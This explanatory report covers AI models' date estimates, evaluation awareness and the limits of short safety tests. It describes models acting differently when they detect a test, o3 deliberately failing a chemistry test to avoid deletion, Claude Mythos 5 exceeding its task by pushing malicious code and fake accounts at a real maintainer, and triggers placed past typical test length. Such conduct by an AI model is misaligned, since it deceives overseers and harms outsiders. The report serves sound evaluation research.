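Without any of these, the model has to estimate the date from its training data, and the estimate tends to be too early. Training data ends months before a model's release, and people go on using the model long afterward. Models also misjudge when their data ends. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude 3 Opus placed the end of its data in 2021, while Anthropic gives August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 instead of January 2025. These errors probably occur because people keep writing about a period for years, so the data contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

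### Two answers about the current year

The year that a model states can differ from the year implied by its grammar, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). Their first task never mentions the present. The model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there", and the researchers compare the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The tense-based year is the first year y for which

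P(past | y) < P(present or future | y).

The second task asks for the current year directly, in ten different wordings, and averages the answers.

The year a model gives when asked and the year its verb tenses imply come from different stages of training. Models first learn from a huge body of general text, and developers then fine-tune them on example conversations. In 13 models that had completed only the first stage, the tense-based year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. Asking directly worked badly at that stage. The answers of one small model, OLMo2-1B, averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten wordings of the question. When the researchers added 200 to every four-digit number in the example conversations, the resulting model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

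The internal mechanisms differ as well. In the larger OLMo2-7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last token of the year, controls the verb's tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a sentence about another year, the tense changed to match that year. This resembles the way models retrieve facts, such as a country's capital from the country's name.

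The direct question had no such fixed location. When the researchers disabled parts of the network in turn, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. The first token often had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time. But they searched for the controlling direction only in the tense task, so they could have missed a shared mechanism for the direct question.

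They then tried to change both years in versions of OLMo2-1B. The table gives the results for two target years:

| Method | Target 1988: stated year | Target 1988: tense-based year | Target 2058: stated year | Target 2058: tense-based year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year given in the system prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2058 | 2030 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2058 | 2050 |
| Editing weights to change the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2058 | 2022 |
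| Editing weights to change the tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2060 |

The prompt results come from a version fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, its stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, while its tense-based year matched in only six (1.7%). The tense-based year always fell between 2019 and 2030.

The gap is narrower in some models. Qwen3.5-27B stated the target year every time, and its tense-based year matched in 53.3% of cases. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 100% and 1.1%. Gemma3-4B changed its tense more reliably than its stated year (39.9% against 23.1%). Still, no model in the study changed both reliably.

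Changing the date in a prompt can therefore reveal behavior that depends on the date the model would state, but it may not change the tense-based year. This matters for any test that changes the date, because researchers have planted date-dependent behavior in models. How much it matters is unclear, because nobody has shown that the tense-based year affects anything beyond grammar. Two further tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, based on factual knowledge, did not yield a clear current year.

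### The winter break test

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to complete tasks. One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. OpenAI said the change was unintentional and that it was looking into a fix, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the theory on GPT-4 Turbo. Lynch collected 477 answers to the same programming task with a system prompt that gave the date as May, and 477 with one that gave it as December. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5% fewer. The p-value was below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, which means that if the two prompts made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million such experiments.

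Some people who later tried to repeat the result failed, according to CIO Dive, but TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* mentions an independent success.

A replication that finds no difference is weak evidence against the effect unless its sample is large enough. Judging from Lynch's figures, the length of individual answers varied with a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 answers per month, a real difference of 212 characters would reach the usual level of statistical significance only about 57% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 140 answers per month.

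The more serious problem is that Lynch used one task and two dates. Suppose the average length of an answer to task p on date d is

L(p, d) = A(p) + M(d) + I(p, d),

where A is the usual length for that task, M is the effect of the date on all tasks, and I is whatever is peculiar to that combination. Lynch measured

[M(December) − M(May)] + [I(p, December) − I(p, May)].

More answers make the estimate of this sum more precise, but separating its two parts requires more tasks. The tiny p-value is good evidence that these two prompts produced answers of different lengths for this task at that time, but not evidence about GPT-4 Turbo's work in general.

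Even the first part concerns only two dates, not two seasons. A fair test of the theory would use many dates from each month, because any two dates might give slightly different results. It would also measure refusals, because users had complained about unfinished work, and a shorter program can still be complete.

Later studies found that arbitrary changes of date do affect answers. Zahran and colleagues gave six models the same questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, with random sampling switched off. Changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong. A change of one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. Most of the switches canceled out, so overall accuracy moved by only about two points. The length of individual answers changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. These figures count changes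 in either direction, so they aren't directly comparable with Lynch's averages, but they make a 5% difference on a single task less surprising.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues came closer to testing for seasonal effects by running nine models under every date in 2024. Accuracy was on average 2.52 points higher on the best date than on the worst for multiple-choice questions, and 7.75 points higher for school mathematics. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, so typical differences are smaller. The multiple-choice questions showed no seasonal pattern. The median correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02, and a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

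That study measured accuracy, not length, and did not include GPT-4 Turbo, so it does not rule out Lynch's effect. But it suggests a simpler explanation for most effects of the date. Rewording the system prompt changed one model's accuracy as much as changing the date did, and the affected answers were mostly ones in which the models had less confidence. Any small change to the prompt could alter such answers, so the date's meaning is irrelevant in these cases.

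### Models that reject the true date

The meaning of the date clearly matters when a model refuses to accept it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the year was 2025. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, accused him of trickery (Digital Watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*). It had no internet connection at the time, and once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologized. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock".

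Missing information does not fully explain this. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes conversations in which the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model treated it in its reasoning as part of a fictional scenario and sometimes concluded that it was being tested. Gemini 2.5 had the same problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user quotes reasoning in which the model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and blamed the user's system clock.

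Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* later measured the behavior with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, and traced it mostly to the example answers used in fine-tuning. The researchers trained copies of the pre-fine-tuning version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with different answers. The copy trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date, but the one trained on answers from the fine-tuning data of Olmo, an open model without the problem, did not.

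Next they singled out the prompts that mentioned dates, a small share of the total:

| Answers to prompts that mention dates | Answers to all other prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts removed | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

Replacing the suspect answers worked, but deleting them did not. Google DeepMind suggests that the remaining answers contain related or milder behavior, which is enough to produce the behavior when nothing contradicts it. One check for telling explanations apart is to retrain a model without the suspect data. Here the behavior would persist after retraining, and a tester might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had not caused it.

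Other models besides Gemini have this problem. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates, in any year, that would most change a model's output. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on general knowledge questions by 36.5 points. The model often refused to answer, citing its knowledge cutoff of December 2023, which its template prints just above the current date. An absurd year alone did not cause a drop this large. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered the model's accuracy on those questions by more than 5.2 points. None of the dates the researchers scored from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss in any of the six models.

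### Whether models sense time passing

A model might estimate elapsed time from the amount of text, since longer replies take longer to write. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, tested this by showing six open models pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asking which had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed. Accuracy ranged from 67% to 92%, and rose to at least 93% for every model when the prompt included token counts.

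In another version, false timestamps showed the longer reply taking less time, and the correct answer was the one that matched the timestamps. Two models trained to reason at length chose it at least 98% of the time, but the two smallest models chose it only 27% and 48% of the time. The small models apparently relied on length even when the prompt contained timestamps.

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that models can infer that longer texts take longer to produce. This is narrower than their conclusion that models have some awareness of passing time. The models could answer without any time having passed, just as a person can tell which of two books took longer to print without seeing them printed.

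The other two experiments have the same limitation. When users said they were in a hurry, answers became 5.5% to 10.6% shorter on average, depending on the test, with little loss of accuracy. This reduction is about the size of Lynch's December effect, and it may occur only because "quick" and "brief" are related words. In the last experiment, four models searched a grid for a bomb, and every token of reasoning used up time on a countdown. Two of them reasoned more briefly as time ran out, but the prompt displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so they were responding to a number in the input, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to its token count.

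### Advice after a gap

A model's advice should often change after a long pause. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which it did not. In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand and bring certain documents. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The appointment has passed, but the notes are unchanged and don't show whether the user went.

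The researchers wrote scenarios of this kind in Chinese and collected 940 responses from five models. They kept the conversation the same and changed only the date and how the agent could learn it. In the basic version, the agent had to call a clock tool. The table covers the responses from 30 and 120 days after the appointment, leaving out those that the automated judge could not classify:

| Model | Called the clock | Called it and still treated the appointment as upcoming |
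|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | – |

The first four models could compare dates almost perfectly when asked to do only that. In 342 of 346 responses across three versions of the test, they noted in their written reasoning that the date had passed. In 116 of these, they still told the user to prepare for the appointment. Nearly all of the 116 came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, so this is a serious weakness of those two models and not a general trait of agents. When the software supplied the clock reading automatically, the error rate rose with the length of the gap, from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

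Putting the date in the user's message reduced the number of errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of responses. A note with today's date, the appointment date and a statement that the appointment had passed reduced errors from 73 to zero in 123 pairs. Su and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is working out that the appointment is over. But the reasoning usually already included that conclusion, so the note may have helped mainly by making it harder to overlook.

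As a side effect of the note, the agent used words associated with a completed appointment in 102 of 189 responses. It hedged in some of these, but the notes didn't record whether the user had gone.

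## Signs that tell a model it is being tested

Gemini 3 sometimes treated a correct date as evidence of a test. Many other features of an input can have the same effect, including simple ones such as an abrupt start to the conversation. A model that responds to such cues can pass every test and still behave differently with real users.

### What gives a test away

Some signs of a test, such as the missing history in the support company's questions, are structural, meaning that they lie in the form of the input and would survive a change of topic:

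| Sign | What the model receives | Structural? |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt start | A complete task in the first message, with no history | Yes |
| Known benchmark format | Lettered answer options, or a hidden string called a "flag" to retrieve | Yes |
| Tidy files | A folder that holds only what the task needs | Mostly |
| Implausible date | A date far from the model's own estimate | No, but it isn't part of the request either |
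| Loaded question | A single plainly harmful request, or a temptation left in an agent's path | No |

Rewording a test question doesn't remove structural signs of testing, such as an abrupt start. An abrupt start also coincides with a short context and a low turn number. A chatbot whose behavior changes at turn 20 may therefore be responding to the turn number, the context length, or the fact that few tests last that long.

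Models themselves cite several of these signs. When Needham and colleagues asked models in 2025 why they took a transcript for a test, some pointed to its formatting, artificial-looking web pages or flags, and the best models named the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) searched for the questions that best helped each of six models separate tests from real use. For four of the six, the best set included a question about whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally, with spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone or follow-ups that react to the last answer.

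### Whether the model can tell

A model may be able to tell a test from real use without saying so, and may say so without acting differently, so recognizing a test, mentioning it and changing behavior each need separate evidence. Researchers usually measure recognition by showing the model a finished transcript and asking whether it came from a test.

Needham and colleagues, from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and the testing organization Apollo Research, asked nine models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ordinary chat, the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77. Two human reviewers scored 0.81 on chat and 0.996 on agents. All the models guessed "test" too often.

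Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 mostly newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked a model up to five questions about each transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done better on Needham's transcripts, so the new set is probably harder and the two studies' scores aren't comparable. Among each company's models, though, the newest scored highest.

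Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test can depend on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks made of realistic work, GPT-5.4 indicated a test at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but more than 89% of the time when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. The style of a transcript also affects the ratings. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, a share that would be zero in an unbiased measurement.

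Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't detect a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This is reasonable but not certain, since an answer can understate what a model has detected. Venkatesh's small models, for example, gave the wrong count while representing the right one internally. A model could also answer dishonestly, and Li and colleagues know of no study that has checked for this. In favor of the upper limit, a finished transcript contains more evidence than a model has in the middle of a test.

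A model's ability to recognize a test also depends on the test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI lab (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). None of the four models they tested could reliably tell the simulated runs from real ones.

### Whether it says so

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Developers often count these remarks because they are easy to find, but the count can fall even as models get better at recognizing tests. In AISI's testing, reported in O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

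Training can also make such remarks more common. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If a(x) is the internal activity at the last token of prompt x, the direction that separates the two settings is

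v = average of [a(real user) − a(evaluator)] over the 16 pairs.

To score any other prompt x, the researchers scaled v to length 1 and took its dot product with a(x). A lower score means the prompt is more test-like. At each model's best layer, this score separated the prompts of an honesty benchmark from real chat messages with an AUC above 0.7. The two collections differ in more than their purpose, so the direction may partly track style.

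At least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal score barely predicted which replies did. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no better than the correlation for a random direction.

A model's behavior can reveal that it has recognized a test even when it does not say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. The planted trigger is the test setting itself. If the model adds the hints without mentioning a test, it has presumably still recognized one.

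### Whether it acts differently

In *Evaluation Faking* (2025, revised March 2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues gave 17 models 313 harmful requests under eight conditions, with each request wrapped in a role-play designed to defeat refusals. In their central experiment, they began the model's reasoning for it with a statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe replies rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B.

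The statement clearly changes what models do. But a statement about a safety test also mentions safety, which might affect their behavior even without the idea of a test. And because the researchers supplied the statement, the experiment doesn't show how often models think of being tested on their own.

When the models had a memory of their five most recent test exchanges, the share of replies whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 21.7% to 55.3%, and the share of safe replies rose from 35.9% to 64.1%. A memory of ordinary chats had no similar effect.

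Stated recognition probably explains only about half of that gain. Without memory, 21.7% of replies already contained the statement, and supplying it every time raised safety by 31 points. This implies that replies with the statement were about 40 points safer than replies without it. At that rate, a 33.6-point rise in stated recognition should add about 13 points of safety, but Fan and colleagues observed 28. The rest may come from unstated recognition or from models imitating refusals in the remembered exchanges. Llama 3.3 70B fits either explanation, since memory raised its safe replies by 17.6 points but didn't raise its stated recognition.

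A model's reply can also contradict its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe replies in 94.4% of the cases where its reasoning had leaned toward refusing.

In about 32,000 runs on six models, an independent researcher found that whether the prompt was framed as a test or as real use predicted changes in refusal more reliably than mentions of a test in the model's reasoning. No single phrase added to the prompts had a significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, although the combined effect was consistent with a sum of small ones. These results are correlational and can't show whether the framing affected refusal because the models recognized a test or in some more direct way.

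In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem of Microsoft located activity associated with test awareness in several open reasoning models. Without changing the prompt, they steered the models toward or away from this activity and measured the effect on their behavior, including compliance with harmful requests. Steering commonly replaces the activity a with a + αv at each step of writing, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The effect on safety was significant but differed from model to model, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that it varied in direction as well as size.

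Steering comes closest to testing cause and effect, but Heidari and colleagues found that at high strengths it can degrade a model's output. Qwen3-32B sometimes returned nothing, and a careless evaluator could count those empty replies as refusals.

Recognizing a test can lead a model to opposite conclusions, which may help explain why the direction of the effect varies. The model could conclude that it should refuse because its conduct is being graded, or that it can comply because no real person is involved and the harmful request can do no harm.

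### Real people mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated. UK AISI had given it a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a flag, and had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

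Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the code and inserted between 0 and 16 clarifications into the software's summary of the earlier work. These clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They tested nine amounts of clarification and let the model continue 25 times for each. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

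With about four clarifications about the maintainer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs.

An honest mistake about the setting doesn't explain this well. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave reasons that didn't support the answer. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers have. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. Every reason the researchers judged invalid favored the maintainer being simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training for task completion encouraged it, though they had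 no access to the training process. If they are right, a model's statement that it is in a simulation may result from the course of action it has already taken rather than cause it.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
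| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterward. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

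GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, yet it attacked in about a third of runs overall. The attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets existed, but they are weaker evidence of what the model would do to real people. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 attacked in no runs, but their stated reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

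### How far awareness can distort a result

Suppose a model behaves safely at a rate s₁ when it takes itself to be in a test and s₀ when it doesn't. If it thinks so in a share r of test runs and a share q of real conversations, the test overstates its safety by

(r − q)(s₁ − s₀).

People who consider the distortion serious can point to how often some models recognize tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable. Suppose a model recognized 80% of tests (r), as Opus 4.6 did when questioned, and mistook 10% of real use for tests (q). If recognition added the 33 points that Fan and colleagues measured, a test would overstate the model's safety by 23 points. These figures come from different models and methods, so the calculation shows only that a large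 error is possible.

Awareness of being tested can also distort tests of ability. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. The note gave o3 a reason to fail, so the result is weak evidence of what o3 would do if it recognized an ordinary test.

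Correlations are weaker evidence that awareness of a test changes a model's behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. A plainly harmful request is more likely to look like a test and more likely to be refused, so these remarks and refusals would occur together even if awareness had no effect.

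The case for a small effect rests on s₁ − s₀. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about a test in the reasoning of open models and found at most small changes in the answers. The same paper cites an experiment in which similar edits did change how often models acted covertly. Fan's much larger effect may be partly due to the role-play, which left the average model with only 26.5% safe replies at the start and therefore plenty of room to improve. A small average change can also hide larger changes that cancel out, as happened when Zahran and colleagues changed the date.

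These experiments measure the effect of stated awareness, but a model may also respond to a test it recognizes without saying so. If r also approaches 100%, nearly every test run measures s₁ rather than s₀. Opus 5.5's record of no attacks would then be consistent with a model that behaves well everywhere or one that behaves well only when observed.

Bad conduct in a test is easier to interpret, though the model may think the situation is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even then. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Mythos 5 called a real maintainer simulated, and OpenAI found signs of this mistake in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

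## Why short tests cannot see late behavior

A model can pass a test without recognizing it as one if the test ends before an unwanted behavior begins. For example, if the behavior starts at the ninth turn and every test episode stops at the eighth, the test won't detect it. Many safety tests are that short. Most real conversations are short too, but a noticeable minority run longer than the tests.

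### How long the tests are

Most safety tests send a model one harmful prompt and grade the reply. Multi-turn tests commonly run for three to ten turns, according to Salmani and Lewis. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests companion chatbots, uses conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, with 1,300 of each. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, stops at three turns, partly to control costs and partly because 74% of its conversations had finished or reached their harmful goal by then. Models specialized in medicine already scored much lower in the later turns, so the test showed the start of a decline but not how far it would go.

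Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report released with the model, describes the company's own tests using single messages and longer conversations in which another Claude model plays the user. In the tests on suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt responded safely to 99.3% of risky single messages but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of the longer conversations. With the system prompt from Anthropic's app, the figures were 100% and 94%.

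A model that handles 99.3% of messages safely would get through ten in a row 93% of the time, so occasional slips adding up would not explain the gap between 99.3% and 60%. But the longer conversations have different content and their own grading rules, so the extra turns may account for only part of the gap.

Anthropic also had other models probe the same model in about 4,100 simulated investigations. It lists weaker coverage of very long runs as one of this method's limitations, since it may take many turns to talk a model into bad behavior.

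Much longer tests exist for other purposes. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) tests memory with generated chats that average 107 turns in the shortest version and 7,757 in the longest.

### How long real conversations are

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. The median conversation had two turns, but a few ran to hundreds, which raised the mean to 4.62. People choose what to share, so the sample may not be typical. *WildChat* (2024) covers about a million conversations from users who received free access to ChatGPT in return for their logs. About 59% had a single turn, and 3.7% had more than ten.

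Conversation length also varies by product. In part of the ShareChat data, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of three exchanges per conversation for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but only one for Perplexity, which people use mainly for search. Gemini's mean was 11.2, so a typical Gemini conversation is a poor guide to the long ones.

The most direct comparison comes from a customer support chatbot that handles card deliveries for the bank Nubank. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 in which a model played the customer:

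| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of turns | 3 | 6 |
| At least 6 turns | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| At least 8 turns | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| More than 8 turns | Roughly 5% to 10% | None |
| Median words written by the customer | 19 | 111 |

The simulated conversations were longer on average, but the software stopped them at eight turns. The 95th percentile for real customers was ten turns, so between 5% and 10.6% of them reached a ninth turn. Behavior that began at the ninth turn would affect those customers without appearing in the simulations. The simulations might be the better test for a trigger based on the amount of text, because the simulated customers wrote almost six times as much. Nubank used the simulations only to choose which versions to try on customers, and then measured those versions in live experiments.

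Turn counts are a poor guide to the length of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, but each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Four such turns come to roughly 40 actions and 13,000 tokens of output, not counting the files the agent reads.

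Some agent tests last only a few steps. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses the ASEval benchmark, where a run averages 6.7 steps, counting user messages and tool results. A typical Claude Code session would have about 44 by the same count.

### Too few episodes, or none that could fail

Let c be the share of episodes that reach a trigger's condition, and a the activation rate among those episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n episodes is

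1 − (1 − ca)ⁿ.

If c is small, the test may miss the behavior, but the chance of seeing it approaches 100% as n grows. If c is zero, the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 for every n. *CompanionSafe* has 5,200 conversations across its four lengths, none longer than seven turns. Running each conversation a thousand times would give very precise failure rates for turns one to seven but could not reveal behavior that begins at turn nine.

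Anthropic writes in its card that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well. A behavior that appeared once in 100,000 investigations would have only a 4% chance of turning up in 4,100. Running about 300,000 would raise that chance to 95%, at great expense. The card also mentions the problem of behavior that appears only in very long runs, which even 300,000 short investigations would miss.

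The zero is correct only if the behavior never starts early, but it occasionally did in the models Lu and colleagues trained. Short tests can also detect the start of a gradual decline, such as the one Salmani and Lewis measured, but they can't show how far it goes.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a test of n independent episodes finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

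(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the bound holds with 95% confidence.

If the support company had found no wrong promises in its 5,000 one-turn episodes, the rule would put the failure rate below 0.06%. But that bound applies only to opening messages like the ones in the test. The rate at turn 20 could be anything from 0% to 100%, because every test episode ended after one turn.

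The same caution applies to a sample with only a few long conversations. If 1,000 real conversations contain no failures, the bound is 0.3% for conversations in general. If only 50 of them reached turn nine, the bound for conversations of that length is 6%.

The bound is also weaker when episodes are similar. Anthropic's new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake personas, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If a model passed all 160, the rule would give a bound of 1.9%. But if failure depended mainly on the scenario, the ten conversations in each would nearly repeat each other, and the effective sample would be 16. Up to 17% of such scenarios could then cause failures.

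Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat to its alignment results, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 5% of conversations reach turn nine, the low end of Nubank's range, and the behavior then appears in 98% of them, about the activation rate that Lu and colleagues measured. A randomly chosen conversation then shows the behavior with probability 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

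1 − (1 − 0.049)ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives n = 60. On average, only three of those 60 conversations would reach turn nine, but with such a high activation rate, one is nearly always enough. Less reliable behavior needs far more conversations:

| Conversations in the sample | Appears 98% of the time | Appears 10% of the time | Appears 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic, 5% reaching turn nine | 60 | 598 | 5,990 |
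| All reaching turn nine | 1 | 29 | 299 |
| All ending by turn eight | No number is enough | No number is enough | No number is enough |

For behavior that appears 1% of the time, running every test conversation to turn nine reduces the number of conversations needed by a factor of 20. The company can also run these tests before launch, whereas sampling real traffic finds the behavior only after customers have encountered it.

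These figures hold only if the tester recognizes the behavior every time it appears, which is unlikely if the answers only become less thorough. If the tester noticed only half the cases, finding the 1% behavior in real traffic would take nearly 12,000 conversations.

### Why testers keep conversations short

Long conversations are expensive because the software resends the whole history at every turn. If every turn adds 400 tokens, the model processes 400 tokens at turn 1, 800 at turn 2 and 20,000 at turn 50. The total for N turns is

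400 × N(N + 1)/2,

which comes to 510,000 tokens for 50 turns, against 400 for a single turn. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total.

The next table shows what a tester could do with 5.1 million tokens. The last column gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, for conversations of that length:

| Turns per conversation | Tokens per conversation | Conversations within the budget | Highest compatible failure rate |
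|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 12,750 | 0.02% |
| 9 | 18,000 | 283 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 510,000 | 10 | 26% |

Testing turn nine is practical if the tester knows that turn nine matters. Otherwise, the tester has to divide limited resources between many short conversations, which detect rare failures in early turns, and a few long ones, which detect only common failures and cover fewer topics. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by placing a trigger later in the conversation than testers usually reach.

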